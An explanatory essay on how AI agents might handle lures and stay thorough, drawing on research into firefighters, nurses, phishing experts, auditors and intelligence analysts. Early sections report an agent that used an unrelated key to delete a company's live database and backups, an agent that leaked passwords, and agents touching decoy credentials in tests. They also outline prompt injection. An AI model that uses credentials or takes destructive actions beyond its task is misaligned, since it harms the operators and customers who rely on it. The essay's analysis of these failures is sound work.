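# Can AI agents learn an expert's suspicion without losing their thoroughness?

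## What are expert suspicion, thoroughness and lures?

Expert suspicion is an experienced worker's sense that something is wrong, together with the change in behavior that follows. The sense often comes before the person can say what is wrong. Firefighters, nurses, intelligence analysts and security staff all rely on it, but they also have to be thorough, because skipping a check can do as much damage as walking into a trap. AI systems now do work in which these two demands conflict. Whether they can learn the suspicion and stay thorough depends first on what the terms mean, and everyday usage blurs several of them.

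An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps with tools such as a browser, a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer) or email. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its nightly backup keeps failing. While reading the backup's folders, the agent finds a file called "passwords" that nobody had mentioned, containing what look like working logins to several company systems. The agent can ignore the file, examine it, or use the logins.

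Thoroughness means following up everything that could matter to the task before stopping. This file could well matter, since an expired password is a common reason for a backup to fail. An agent that ignores the file may report that it found no cause when opening it would have revealed one.

Examining the file is often the safe middle course, but what an agent reads can end up in its logs, reports or messages to outside services. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. The harm came from reading real passwords, without any trap.

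Using the logins is the riskiest choice. An agent did something close to this on April 24, 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the software when it hit a login problem. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This erased the live customer database and its backups. The whole thing took nine seconds. Railway later said it had restored the data.

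Nobody had planted the key at PocketOS, but the agent with the failing backup cannot be sure that nobody planted the logins in its own file. They may be a lure, which is anything planted to draw a person or agent into an action that serves whoever planted it. An attacker might have left them there so that the agent sends company data to the wrong server, or the company's own security team might have left them. Intruders commonly take passwords from files, and MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, lists groups and tools that do it. One of the listed intruders used an AI agent, Claude Code, to pull authentication certificates out of configuration files.

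Defenders exploit this habit with two kinds of fake. A honeytoken, or canary, is a fake file, password or key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake system or service with no legitimate use, so contact with it reveals an intruder. An early Symantec paper on honeytokens (2003) gives an example that combines the two. The security team writes a bogus email giving the chief financial officer a new login to the company's financial database, and leaves it in senior management's mail. The login is a honeytoken, and the server it leads to is a decoy. Anyone who tries the login has been reading someone else's mail. Some honeytokens only need to be opened. For example, a hospital can add a medical record for an invented patient named John F. Kennedy and look into any employee who opens it.

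The method works because no one has a proper reason to touch the fake. But Symantec warned that a confused employee might touch a honeytoken, and that defenders need other evidence to establish intent. An honest agent repairing a backup can easily make the same mistake. If it tries one of the fake logins to see whether it works, the person who receives the alarm can't immediately tell it from a thief.

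### Noticing, judging and acting

Wariness is readiness to suspect a lure and to change one's actions because of it. The definition includes the change in action because the word "suspicion" conflates three steps that don't always occur together.

The agent first has to notice something odd, such as a password file in a folder where logins don't belong, or one dated much later than the files around it. Then it has to judge whether the oddity may be a lure. Most oddities aren't, because people often leave passwords in silly places. Finally, it has to change what it does, for example by leaving the logins alone and asking the person who set the task. An agent can fail at any of these steps. It may notice nothing odd, or notice the oddity but attribute it to a careless colleague, or write in its notes that the file looks like bait and try the passwords anyway.

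Psychologists' definitions of suspicion tend to leave out the last step, acting on it. In *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) reviewed research from fields as different as marketing and neurology. They concluded that suspicion consists of uncertainty, extra thinking (such as coming up with other explanations for a discrepancy), and a perception that someone may mean harm, all occurring at once. This definition describes noticing and judging well. It also separates suspicion from plain doubt, since a person can be very unsure about a failing backup without imagining that anybody is behind it. But it doesn't include action, so someone can meet all three conditions and still click on a phishing link.

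There is some evidence that people are better at judging than at acting on doubt. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of phishing (fraudulent email that tries to get the reader to hand over information or click on something harmful), participants correctly judged about three in four of both the phishing and the genuine emails. They could also choose to seek more information before deciding, which is roughly the "examine it" option in the password case. They did so for 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones. Both rates may be low because participants knew they were there to tell fakes from real emails and may have felt sure enough without checking. The similarity of the rates is more concerning, because extra checking is most useful when something is wrong, and participants were barely more likely to check the phishing emails.

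The recognition–action gap is the difference between how often a model says it suspects a trap and how often it avoids the trap. In *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI security agents, agents touched decoys or honeytokens in 39 to 57% of the runs that contained them, although some agents often recognised the deception.

### Lures that deceive and lures that tempt

Suppose the company's agent also handles bills, and it receives an invoice that looks like the usual one from a regular supplier but lists a fraudster's bank account. This lure works by deception, because paying invoices is the agent's job and paying this one would be right if it were genuine. All the harm comes from a false belief, so the only protection inside the agent is to doubt the invoice. Prompt injection usually works the same way. Someone places text in material an agent reads to give it new instructions, such as a line on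 a web page made to look like a message from the agent's employer.

An unguarded key tempts an agent because using it would make the task easier, and this can happen even if the agent believes nothing false about whose key it is. Nobody gave the agent the key, and it opens a system outside the task. Whether the key is real or a honeytoken affects what happens next, but not whether the agent may use it.

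A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the action would be acceptable if the item were exactly what it seems. Acting on a genuine invoice would be acceptable, so an agent needs suspicion to catch a fake one. Using the key would be unacceptable even if it were genuine, so respecting the limits of the task should be enough, whether or not the key is a trap.

The PocketOS case is a fairly clean illustration because it involved no lure. Cyber Security News reported that the key the agent found existed solely for managing web domains. Even the most skilful trap-spotter would have correctly concluded that the key was genuine. The agent failed to consider that a genuine key for managing domains gave it no permission to delete storage. Afterwards it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive command that nobody asked for. That description of its conduct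 is accurate, but Live Science rightly cautioned against reading it as real understanding, since a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation.

Suspicion is also an unreliable defence against temptation. An agent that leaves keys alone only because they might be traps will use them once it is confident they are not. Its good behaviour would then depend on keeping it deceived, or at least unsure, about which keys are traps.

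The distinction is not always clear. Limits are often unstated. The agent repairing the backup is probably allowed to use the backup's own password but not the payroll login on the next line, though nobody has told it so. A lure can also deceive an agent about what it is permitted to do. If the password file opened with a note saying that maintenance agents may use these accounts, an agent that fully respected its limits could still go wrong because it would be mistaken about what they were. In that situation wariness matters again, and so does asking someone.

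Lures of either sort also differ in how strongly they attract people, and researchers can measure the difference. *Honeyquest* (2024) used questionnaires to test 25 deception techniques for web applications on 35 professionals and 12 players of hacking contests. Even this fairly expert group fell for traps about 37% of the time.

### Telling lures apart, or doubting everything

Suppose the agent receives 100 emails, 10 of which are lures. The base rate is the share of all items the agent encounters that are lures, here 10%. The agent flags 6 of the lures. It also flags 9 of the 90 legitimate emails. These 9 are false alarms, which are legitimate items treated as lures.

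The company wants the agent to catch more lures. One way is to tell it to be more suspicious. It might then flag 9 of the lures, along with 36 of the legitimate emails. This lowers only its threshold, or criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before treating an item as a lure. The other way is to teach the agent something true about lures, for example that fake invoices tend to come with a changed account number. It might then flag the same 9 lures with only the original 9 false alarms. This improves its discrimination, which is how well a judge tells lures from legitimate items, regardless of the judge's general level of suspicion. Researchers write discrimination as d′, pronounced "d-prime".

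If the agent is tested only on lures, it scores 9 out of 10 in both cases, so the test can't show which trainer did better. The difference shows up in the legitimate emails. A careful test therefore includes clean–trap pairs, in which the same task runs once without a planted lure and once with one.

Studies of misinformation have found this problem in people. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong various fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, and news reports about misinformation. The participants then rated true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of the material lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. In Hong Kong the effects were mostly not statistically significant, and in the United States they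 had disappeared a week later. A lower threshold for suspicion would reduce belief in both kinds of claim, though discrimination between them could also have improved somewhat.

Training does not have to end this way. A consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a recent meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance improved their overall ability to tell true from false. According to the statement, this teaching may also cause some general scepticism, though that may partly be an artefact of how researchers design the tests.

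The two quantities can be separated in practice. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, measured both. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, a gap of 1.12 on a standard scale of effect size. They were also slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, a lean towards doubt of 0.32 on the same kind of scale.

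Teaching people about lures can make them suspect genuine messages too. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* tested ways of teaching people to spot phishing, including conversation with a voice assistant. One participant had evidently learned that phishing emails often borrow the authority of an important sender, and called a genuine email from a mayor's office phishing because a mayor has authority. Authority is a real cue, but mayors' offices also send genuine email, and the participant had no sense of how often.

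An agent should be more suspicious, and accept more false alarms, if fraudsters start to target the company or if a single mistake would now do far more harm than before. Calibrated wariness rises and falls with the real probability of a lure and the harm it would do. It requires a sensible threshold for suspicion and discrimination, the ability to tell lures from genuine cases. Discrimination is much harder to teach by instruction, because it takes more than telling an agent to be careful.

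Much of what researchers know about how people acquire such skill comes from naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions at work under time pressure and uncertainty. The field grew out of field studies in the 1980s, including interviews with fireground commanders (recounted in Klein, 2008), and took shape at a conference in Dayton, Ohio, in September 1989. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects the results of that conference. The field's main tool is cognitive task analysis, which uses structured interviews to identify the cues and judgments behind skilled work.

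Klein and Wright (2016) recall in *Macrocognition* that the US Navy had a particular reason to be interested. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was an attacking fighter, a disastrous false alarm. Unlike an attacker, a fire has no intentions, so a fireground commander's unease lacks the perception of ill will that Bobko and colleagues count as part of suspicion. The fireground studies therefore bear most directly on how people notice that something is wrong, and less on how they work out that somebody has planted it.

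## How do experienced people notice that something is wrong?

Experienced people often notice trouble because it breaks a pattern they know well. The best-known account is the recognition-primed decision model, which describes how they settle on an action within seconds. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, built the model from interviews with 26 fire officers who averaged 23 years of experience.

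The officers hardly compared options at all, though the researchers had expected them to compare just two when short of time. The researchers identified 156 moments when an officer could have acted in more than one way. At 127 of them, the officer had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what usually works. The officers mostly felt that there had been nothing to decide.

### From a familiar pattern to an action

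*Insight* (Klein, 2011) describes an ordinary case in which a fire commander arrived at a single-family house, saw smoke coming from the back and took it for a kitchen fire. Recognising the type of fire gave him four things at once. He had expectations, chiefly that water would soon knock the fire down, and a goal, which was to put it out rather than to search for people or protect the houses nearby. He also knew which cues to watch, such as whether another house stood close enough to catch fire, and what to do first, which was to send a crew into the house with a hose.

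Klein asked the commander why he hadn't kept the crew outside and sprayed the fire through a back window. The commander said that would have driven the fire deeper into the house. So he had made a choice, for a good reason, without feeling that he was choosing.

When a situation matches the pattern well, the officer acts straight away. When something about it is unusual, the officer first imagines carrying out the action and looks for what might go wrong. In one rescue that Klein and colleagues recorded, a semi-conscious woman lay face down on the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander took less than a minute to decide how to secure her. He imagined moving her into position for the standard harness, which fastens from the front, and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He imagined attaching it from behind and saw that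 this would strain her back. A second kind of strap had the same problems. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens easily from behind, and he called for it.

The commander had considered the options one at a time and chosen the first that seemed to work, a ladder belt. He didn't foresee that a belt made to fit sturdy firefighters in heavy coats would be too loose for a slender woman. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better. When people imagine an action in advance, they catch only the problems they think to imagine.

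### When an expectation fails

Expectations help people prepare for what comes next. In the model, people become suspicious when events surprise them by departing from what the pattern led them to expect. They may have misread the situation and need to think again.

In *Sources of Power*, Klein (1998) describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a one-storey house to fight a fire that seemed to be in the kitchen at the back. They sprayed it twice, and each time it roared back at them. They retreated a few steps. The lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong, though he couldn't say what, and ordered everybody out. As soon as they had left, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, and he hadn't known the house had one.

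The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but Klein's questions brought out a plainer explanation. A kitchen fire should have weakened under the water, and this one didn't. The living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire could have made it. A fire that hot should also have been loud, but the house was quiet. The main fire was in the basement, so the water never reached it, the heat rose from below, and the floor muffled the noise. The lieutenant worked out none of this while he was inside. He knew only that the fire was not behaving like a kitchen fire.

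He therefore noticed that something was wrong and left before he had formed much of a judgment about the cause. He didn't need to know the cause, because leaving made sense for almost any cause he might have found.

In the fireground interviews, Klein and colleagues found that a mismatch made the officer reassess the situation in only three of the 156 moments they examined. Their study therefore provides good evidence about how experts recognise familiar situations but much less about how they become suspicious.

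### How researchers draw out what experts notice

These findings come from interviews using the critical decision method, a form of cognitive task analysis. The interviewer asks for one difficult incident and lets the person tell it from beginning to end. They then go back over it to build a timeline and mark the points where the person made a judgment. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person saw, heard and knew at that moment. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what a less experienced colleague might have done. Interviewers avoid asking why the person acted, because people may make up reasons in response.

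Asking people about particular incidents can bring out knowledge that general questions do not. Klein's colleague Beth Crandall wanted to know how nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection, sometimes before laboratory tests showed it. When she asked in general terms, they said it was intuition or experience and had nothing to add, but when she asked each nurse about a specific baby, they remembered in detail what had caught their attention.

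Crandall compiled the signs into a list, checked it with specialists, and later used it in training. According to Klein, almost half of the signs weren't in the medical literature, and some were the opposite of the signs in adults. Adults with infections tend to become more irritable, while premature babies tend to become less so. If a tiny baby has cried at every weighing and one day doesn't, an experienced nurse worries.

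The method's main weakness is that it relies on memory. The 1988 fireground report contains what is almost certainly the original record of the floor collapse, and its details differ from the later version. In the report, the officer is a captain, the house has two and a half storeys, and the fire had happened ten years before the interview. The captain orders his crew out but stays behind because he wrongly believes that one of his men is missing. The floor of the next room then gives way and he jumps out of a window. The ineffective water, the heat and the quiet appear in both versions, so the central point is the same. But much else changed between the two tellings, and the captain's own memory may have changed in the ten years before the interview.

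People can also be sincerely wrong about which cue they used. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, Michael Riley, the air defence officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a new blip on the radar. Within about five seconds he believed it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile. American A-6 aircraft had been flying through the same area at the same speed and looked identical on the screen. Riley waited about 40 seconds until another radar showed that the object was flying low, as a Silkworm would, and then shot it down. The crew worried for the next four hours that they had hit an American plane, but the object was a Silkworm.

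Two years later Riley told Klein's group that the blip had seemed to accelerate, but the recording shows no acceleration. Rob Ellis, a British defence researcher, eventually worked out a likelier cue. Because the missile flew lower than the aircraft, the ground hid it from the radar for longer, and it first appeared farther from the coast than the aircraft usually did. To someone used to the aircraft, it must have seemed to cover that distance very fast. Riley agreed that this might be the answer. Although his judgment was excellent, recruits trained on his mistaken explanation would have learned to look for an acceleration that never happened.

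These interviews also contain few false alarms, because interviewers ask for memorable incidents, and pulling a crew out of a house that turns out to be sound isn't very memorable. The interviews show how suspicion arises, but not how often it is right.

### Two nurses and one infant

In 2005 Klein, Pliske, Crandall and Woods published the fullest account from these interviews of problem detection, their term for how people first become concerned that events are going wrong. They reviewed more than 1,000 incident accounts from earlier studies of nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers, firefighters and others. They also interviewed five wildland firefighters and three surgeons who remove gallbladders through small incisions, some of whom set a time limit on a doubtful situation before changing course. They focused on hard cases with subtle signs and did not count how often each pattern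 occurred. They presented their conclusions as hypotheses, partly because of the problems with memory.

Their central case comes from Crandall's work with nurses. An instructor was supervising a new nurse who had nearly finished her orientation. Walking past an incubator, the instructor saw that the baby's colour was off, its skin was blotchy and its belly was slightly rounded. She stopped to look further. The chart showed an unstable temperature, and a small heel puncture made several minutes earlier for a blood test was still bleeding. The trainee thought the baby seemed rather sleepy. The instructor went straight to the doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered tests. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

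The trainee had noticed that the baby's temperature had fallen at four readings in a row, and she had turned up the heat in the incubator because she thought the baby was getting cold. The instructor took the same readings, together with the baby's skin and bleeding, as signs that the baby was getting sick.

The trainee was careful and had enough information, but she didn't know that these particular signs belong together. More general suspicion might only have made her turn up the heat sooner. Knowing which signs belong together helps a person tell real problems from false alarms, which a lower threshold for suspicion cannot do.

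### Do small doubts add up?

The two nurses' cases challenge an older theory, proposed by the management scholar D. A. Cowan in 1986. According to the theory, small gaps build up unnoticed between how things are and how people want them to be. Once the gaps pass a threshold, people notice them and then decide whether they are a problem. The theory is intuitive, but Cowan did not derive it from records of people detecting problems.

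Klein, Pliske, Crandall and Woods accepted much of Cowan's account of the factors that affect detection, but they thought the core of the theory was too limited. They argued that people react more to gaps between what they see and what they expected than to gaps between what they see and what they want. The lieutenant's fire fits this well. No firefighter wants a house to burn, but the lieutenant was alarmed because this one wasn't burning the way he expected.

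They also objected that Cowan takes the gaps for granted, as if a person only had to add them up. The trainee had four falling temperatures in front of her and did not see them as signs of illness. What counts as a cue depends on what a person already understands. The instructor didn't need a long series of signs. She was concerned from the first glance, and that concern led her to the chart and the heel.

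This creates a puzzle, since it seems that a person must already suspect a problem to see the signs of it. The four researchers answer that in subtle cases, seeing the sign and rethinking the situation may be the same mental act. For the instructor, seeing blotchy skin was seeing a baby in trouble. That is plausible as a description of how it feels to an expert, but it is hard to test, because interviews after the event can't separate two things that happen at the same instant.

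Cowan's theory may also be easier to defend than the four researchers allow. A defender could say that the instructor's experience gave each sign more weight, so she reached the threshold at a glance. That reply doesn't explain where the weights come from, which matters most to anyone who hopes to teach the skill. The researchers also wavered a little, writing that none of their cases fitted a steady build-up but describing some in which several anomalies together aroused suspicion.

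One of their examples shows both processes. A nurse saw fine tremors on one side of a very premature baby and suspected seizures on the first night. The doctors disagreed. Over the next nights the tremors grew stronger and more frequent, the baby's oxygen level dropped with each one, and its tongue moved as if it were sucking, a reflex that babies so premature don't normally have. By the third night she had persuaded one doctor to order tests, which found a severe bleed. The baby recovered with treatment. The nurse had become suspicious early, from very little evidence, but the doctor needed more before ordering tests.

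### Expertise, alertness and attention

The four researchers singled out expertise, alertness and attention as the main influences on whether a person notices a subtle problem. Expertise gives people, among other things, a sense of what normally happens, so they can notice when something fails to happen. Klein observes in *Sources of Power* that the absence of a key event surprises experts but not novices, because novices don't yet know what to expect.

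An absence can also be reassuring. The knowledge that makes an expert suspicious of a quiet fire can also make a warning less alarming. During the Gulf War, a US naval commander received a report that the Iraqis had fired an Exocet missile in his direction. He prepared his crew, but then noticed that none of the other ships nearby was sending messages about a missile, though they should all have been tracking it if it were real. He rightly decided that the report was probably wrong, and turned most of his attention to other things while keeping his defences up.

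Alertness is the main part of what the researchers called "stance", a person's general attitude to the situation. Stance can range from denial that anything could go wrong to hysteria over every minor sign. Skilled weather forecasters often come to work looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that they will need to watch. Less skilled forecasters tend to go straight to their best estimate. In half of the neonatal intensive care incidents, the nurse was already watchful before the first sign appeared. This suggests that watchfulness helped them notice, but doesn't establish it, because the researchers gave no matching figure for shifts on which nurses missed something.

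Riley was alert on the Gloucester because, some time before the attack, he had imagined himself in the place of the Iraqi missile crew. Allied forces were about to overrun their site, so they would soon lose the chance to fire, and a large American battleship was within reach. He concluded that they would probably fire soon, and warned his own crew twice. This comes close to calibrated wariness, because his suspicion rose when the real probability of an attack rose. His suspicion also prepared him to treat an odd blip as a missile when a less worried officer might have let it pass.

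People can interpret only the signs they notice, and they can overlook something directly in front of them if they don't expect it or if it has nothing to do with their task. Noticing is harder in real workplaces, where readings fluctuate even when all is well and instruments break or update slowly. Experts therefore need to understand their instruments as well as the situation. Riley later doubted that he would have noticed anything unusual about the blip if other aircraft had been on the screen.

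### Explaining anomalies away

Noticing an anomaly does little good if the person immediately finds a harmless explanation for it. Often that explanation is right, since most anomalies are harmless and some readings are false. The habit becomes dangerous when someone repeatedly uses it to protect the same mistaken view of the situation. Each explanation seems reasonable by itself, and people lose track of how much contrary evidence they have set aside.

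Studies of real and simulated emergencies in nuclear power plants and steel mills found operators holding on to an interpretation that had been correct, or at least plausible, when they formed it, and explaining away evidence that things had changed. The people who spotted the problem were often newcomers who had no part in the original interpretation. Experts may be even more vulnerable to this mistake than beginners, because they know more ways to account for an inconvenient fact.

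If this is right, people may become more committed to their first interpretation for a while as anomalies mount, and then abandon it all at once. The psychologist Marvin Cohen calls this "snap-back". Klein reports Cohen's view that people keep patching their first explanation until they have another to replace it. The 2005 review adds a testable prediction that even decisive evidence should have less effect on people who have already explained away a series of small anomalies than on people who have not. The four researchers offered this as speculation, with no experiment to support it.

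Explaining evidence away can also support a suspicion. A nurse was caring for a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky, which suggested low blood sugar. A quick test put the level between 45 and 90, above the danger line of 45. She repeated the test several times and got reassuring results, but she didn't believe them. She wondered whether the test strips were faulty or she had rinsed them with water at the wrong temperature. When a laboratory worker happened to come by, the nurse asked for a proper blood test, and the result was 25.

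Like the operators who held on to a mistaken belief, she discounted the data against what she believed. But she had better grounds, because the baby's appearance and size both pointed to low blood sugar. More importantly, she looked for a different kind of test that could have proved her wrong, and without it her persistence would be hard to tell from stubbornness.

### Do people pursue the anomalies they notice?

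Trickett, Schunn and Trafton, in *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, examined this question by recording scientists at work instead of relying on their memories. They filmed two astronomers talking to each other as they studied a galaxy for 53 minutes, and a physicist thinking aloud while checking a computer model's output for 15 minutes. They then counted the features of the data that the scientists remarked on, and how often the scientists came back to each one.

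A third of the 27 features that the astronomers mentioned were unexpected, as were four of the physicist's nine. The scientists gave the unexpected features far more attention. While still looking at the same image, the astronomers referred back to an unexpected feature 7.4 times on average, and to an expected one 1.7 times. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2. The scientists proposed an explanation for most of the unexpected features almost at once, but rarely did so for expected ones.

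The experts kept returning to some anomalies. The astronomers found a region with plenty of gas where no stars seemed to be forming. They tried several explanations and agreed to gloss over it, but were still coming back to it about 20 minutes later. The physicist said he was finished, then interrupted himself to go back to a growth pattern he had apparently already explained.

The result contrasts with laboratory experiments in which people, including scientists, seemed to look for evidence that confirmed their ideas and ignore the rest. Those experiments used abstract puzzles, while these scientists knew their subject and cared about the answer. But three people are a very small sample, and they knew they were being filmed. The method also counts only the anomalies the scientists mentioned, so it can't show how many they overlooked.

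The scientists' situation was also easy because pursuing an anomaly was part of being thorough, and a closer look at a galaxy can't hurt anyone. Plant operators in an emergency have less time and more to lose. For the lieutenant, a closer look at the strange fire could have been fatal. People who notice that something is wrong still have to decide whether to investigate or back away.

An opponent can deliberately make a threat look normal. Klein, Pliske, Crandall and Woods describe a naval exercise in which a cruiser's commander expected a raid by about 40 aircraft. When the radar picked up six, he took them for the leading group, since large raids often arrive in small groups, and sent aircraft to intercept them. The main raid of more than 30 then came from another direction, and the cruiser detected it too late to stop it at a safe distance. The researchers set this case aside as too simple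 for their purposes, since anybody could see the main raid once it appeared on radar. But it is one of the most useful cases in their collection for studying lures, because the six aircraft were a feint that aroused no suspicion by matching what the commander expected to see.

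## How do analysts and security professionals detect deliberate deception?

Unlike a fire, a deceiver tries to supply the cues that the other side expects, which weakens the main way that experienced people notice trouble. The fire lieutenant and the nursing instructor became concerned because events departed from a pattern they knew. In the naval exercise, the six aircraft looked like the first group of the 40 that the commander was expecting, and nothing surprised him until the main raid appeared on a different bearing.

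His experience helped the feint to work. Someone who knew nothing about air raids might have wondered where the other 34 aircraft were.

But a deceiver has to hide something as well as show something, and can fail at either. The six aircraft were convincing, but the attackers still had to hide the main raid's approach. An observer can look for flaws in the display or for evidence the deceiver couldn't control.

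### From an odd email to a suspicious one

For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. He used the critical decision method, the same kind of interview that researchers used to identify the fire officers' cues.

The experts started by taking each email at face value, trying to work out what they were expected to do and how the email related to the rest of their lives. As they read, they noticed small things that were off. Wash gives examples in Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021). A professional email had typos, or an email from a busy executive had none. A bank put account details in the message itself, when it normally just tells customers to log in and read their mail there. A colleague wrote about something they would usually have mentioned in person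 first.

These discrepancies made the experts uncomfortable, but not yet suspicious. Plenty of genuine emails are odd, for example because the boss is having a bad day or the bank has changed its policies. The experts became suspicious when some feature, usually a link the email asked them to click, reminded them that phishing exists and could explain all the discrepancies at once. They then started looking for technical details that could show whether the email was phishing, and afterwards deleted or reported it.

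A link is poor evidence of fraud, since genuine emails are full of links, but it mattered because it brought the right explanation to mind. The trainee nurse had four falling temperatures but no such prompt. Wash's account also fits Cowan's theory of accumulating gaps better than the nursing cases do, because Wash's experts felt a growing need for another explanation as the discrepancies mounted.

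People without technical training seem to notice odd emails quite well too. In *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Nthala and Wash sent a fake IT department email to 31 university staff and interviewed them a few days later. They define suspicion as considering two explanations at once, that the email is what it seems and that it isn't.

One participant, called Alice, sorted her inbox by sender and saw that this message stood apart from all her other IT mail. Her own department had once asked for a special address, so she explained the difference away. Then she noticed a link, which worried her because a colleague had once infected several office computers by clicking one. The email also named her department and gave the IT department's contact details, which reassured her. She thought about asking her contact in IT. But she had recently argued with her boss over an email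 she hadn't acted on, and she didn't want another argument. She clicked the link and filled in the survey.

Alice had been suspicious for most of this, but nearly everything she checked was inside the email, which the sender had written. Another participant, Bob, reasoned that a real policy change would have gone to his whole office. He asked his colleagues, and none of them had received it. That was a much better test, because the sender had no control over what Bob's colleagues would tell him.

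Sixteen people tried to log in on the fake page, but only six remembered the login page when interviewed. They had been trying to reach the survey, and typing a password was just a step toward it. One man became suspicious when he saw the survey and tried to remember whether he had done anything dangerous, but he didn't recall logging in moments before. People examined the email's story but didn't examine the harmful action, logging in, because it was so routine.

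Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, surveyed 297 Americans without technical expertise and found that these users followed much the same process as the experts. They also knew things no filter or IT department could know, such as whether they had been expecting the email and what such emails usually ask for.

These studies are better evidence of how people become suspicious than of how often they do. Wash asked his experts only about their successes. The survey excluded 315 otherwise qualified people who didn't report remembering a suspicious email, and some of them may have fallen for one without finding out. The studies also don't count the genuine emails that people wrongly deleted.

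Almost everyone Wash interviewed noticed several problems with a fake email, but remembering that fraud could explain them was harder. Those who did remember tended to know a story about a particular incident. In one such incident in 2017, an employee of MacEwan University received an email, apparently from a construction contractor, asking to change the account for payments worth almost $12 million. A week later, the real contractor called to ask where the money was.

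### Asking what the deceiver wants

Managers sometimes try to deceive the auditors who check their company's accounts, and they can prepare because they know what auditors look for. Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001), in *Detecting Deception*, asked 24 auditors, all partners in international accounting firms, to review four cases about real companies. The auditors did not know that the companies had manipulated their accounts.

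Many of the 24 auditors missed the manipulations, but a few caught them consistently. All had reached the top of their profession, so seniority alone doesn't explain the difference. Practice probably doesn't either, because an auditor meets very few frauds in a career. The researchers proposed that the successful auditors drew on what they had learned about deception in everyday life. When they found an inconsistency, they interpreted it by considering what the managers wanted and what the managers could have done to get it. This is a version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what someone will do from their goals and beliefs.

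Suppose a company's stock of unsold goods has grown much faster than its sales. An auditor who takes the accounts at face value may accept that the company is preparing for a busy year, but one who thinks about the managers' goals will remember that they are trying to raise money and that overstating the stock makes profits look higher. The second auditor sees that the mismatch could be deliberate, and goes to the warehouse to count the stock.

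This strategy also requires knowledge of accounting. An auditor who doesn't know that overstating inventory raises profits can't work out why anyone would do it. The researchers attributed the failures to gaps and errors in the knowledge needed to apply the strategy to accounts.

To test the idea, Johnson and colleagues wrote a computer program that used these rules of thumb, and it detected the frauds. They then made altered versions containing the errors that each auditor had made. These versions accounted for 84 of the 96 results (24 auditors with four cases each). That is a good fit, but the researchers added the errors after seeing the auditors make them, so it shows that this way of reasoning could produce the results, not that the auditors reasoned this way. All four companies had also cheated, so an auditor who distrusted everybody would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore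 can't show whether successful auditors could tell fraudulent companies from honest ones or were just quick to suspect fraud.

Riley did something similar on HMS Gloucester when he imagined himself in the Iraqi missile crew's place. The commander in the naval exercise could have asked what an opponent with 40 aircraft would want him to believe. One obvious answer is that all 40 were coming from the same direction.

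### Deception as one hypothesis among several

Intelligence analysts have a formal method for questions like this, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to stop analysts from settling on the most likely explanation and then collecting support for it.

The analyst first lists every reasonable hypothesis, and then the evidence, including things that should have happened but didn't. The analyst then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them doesn't help choose between them. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is often not the one with the most evidence for it. The analyst also checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted, and notes what future events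 would change it.

In the naval exercise, the method might have worked as follows if several minutes had passed and no other aircraft had appeared behind the six.

| Evidence | The six lead the main raid | The six are the whole raid | The six are a feint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six aircraft approach in one group | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The commander has good reason to expect about 40 | Fits | Counts against | Fits |
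| No others follow on the same bearing | Counts against | Fits | Fits |

The evidence in the first row persuaded the commander, but it doesn't help choose between the hypotheses. He would have seen that if he had used the method.

In the last column, though, nothing counts against the feint, and with a skilful opponent nothing ever would, because the opponent arranges the evidence to fit. Choosing the hypothesis with the least evidence against it therefore tends to favour deception. Heuer warned analysts about the opposite mistake, dismissing deception because they see no sign of it. He advised them not to reject it until they had disproved it or had at least searched systematically and found nothing. That is good advice for an analyst with time to search, but it doesn't include a base rate for deception, and without one the table can make almost anything look like deception.

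Searching the other bearings would have been an easy test. The search would probably have found nothing if the six were leading the main raid, and more than 30 aircraft if they were a feint.

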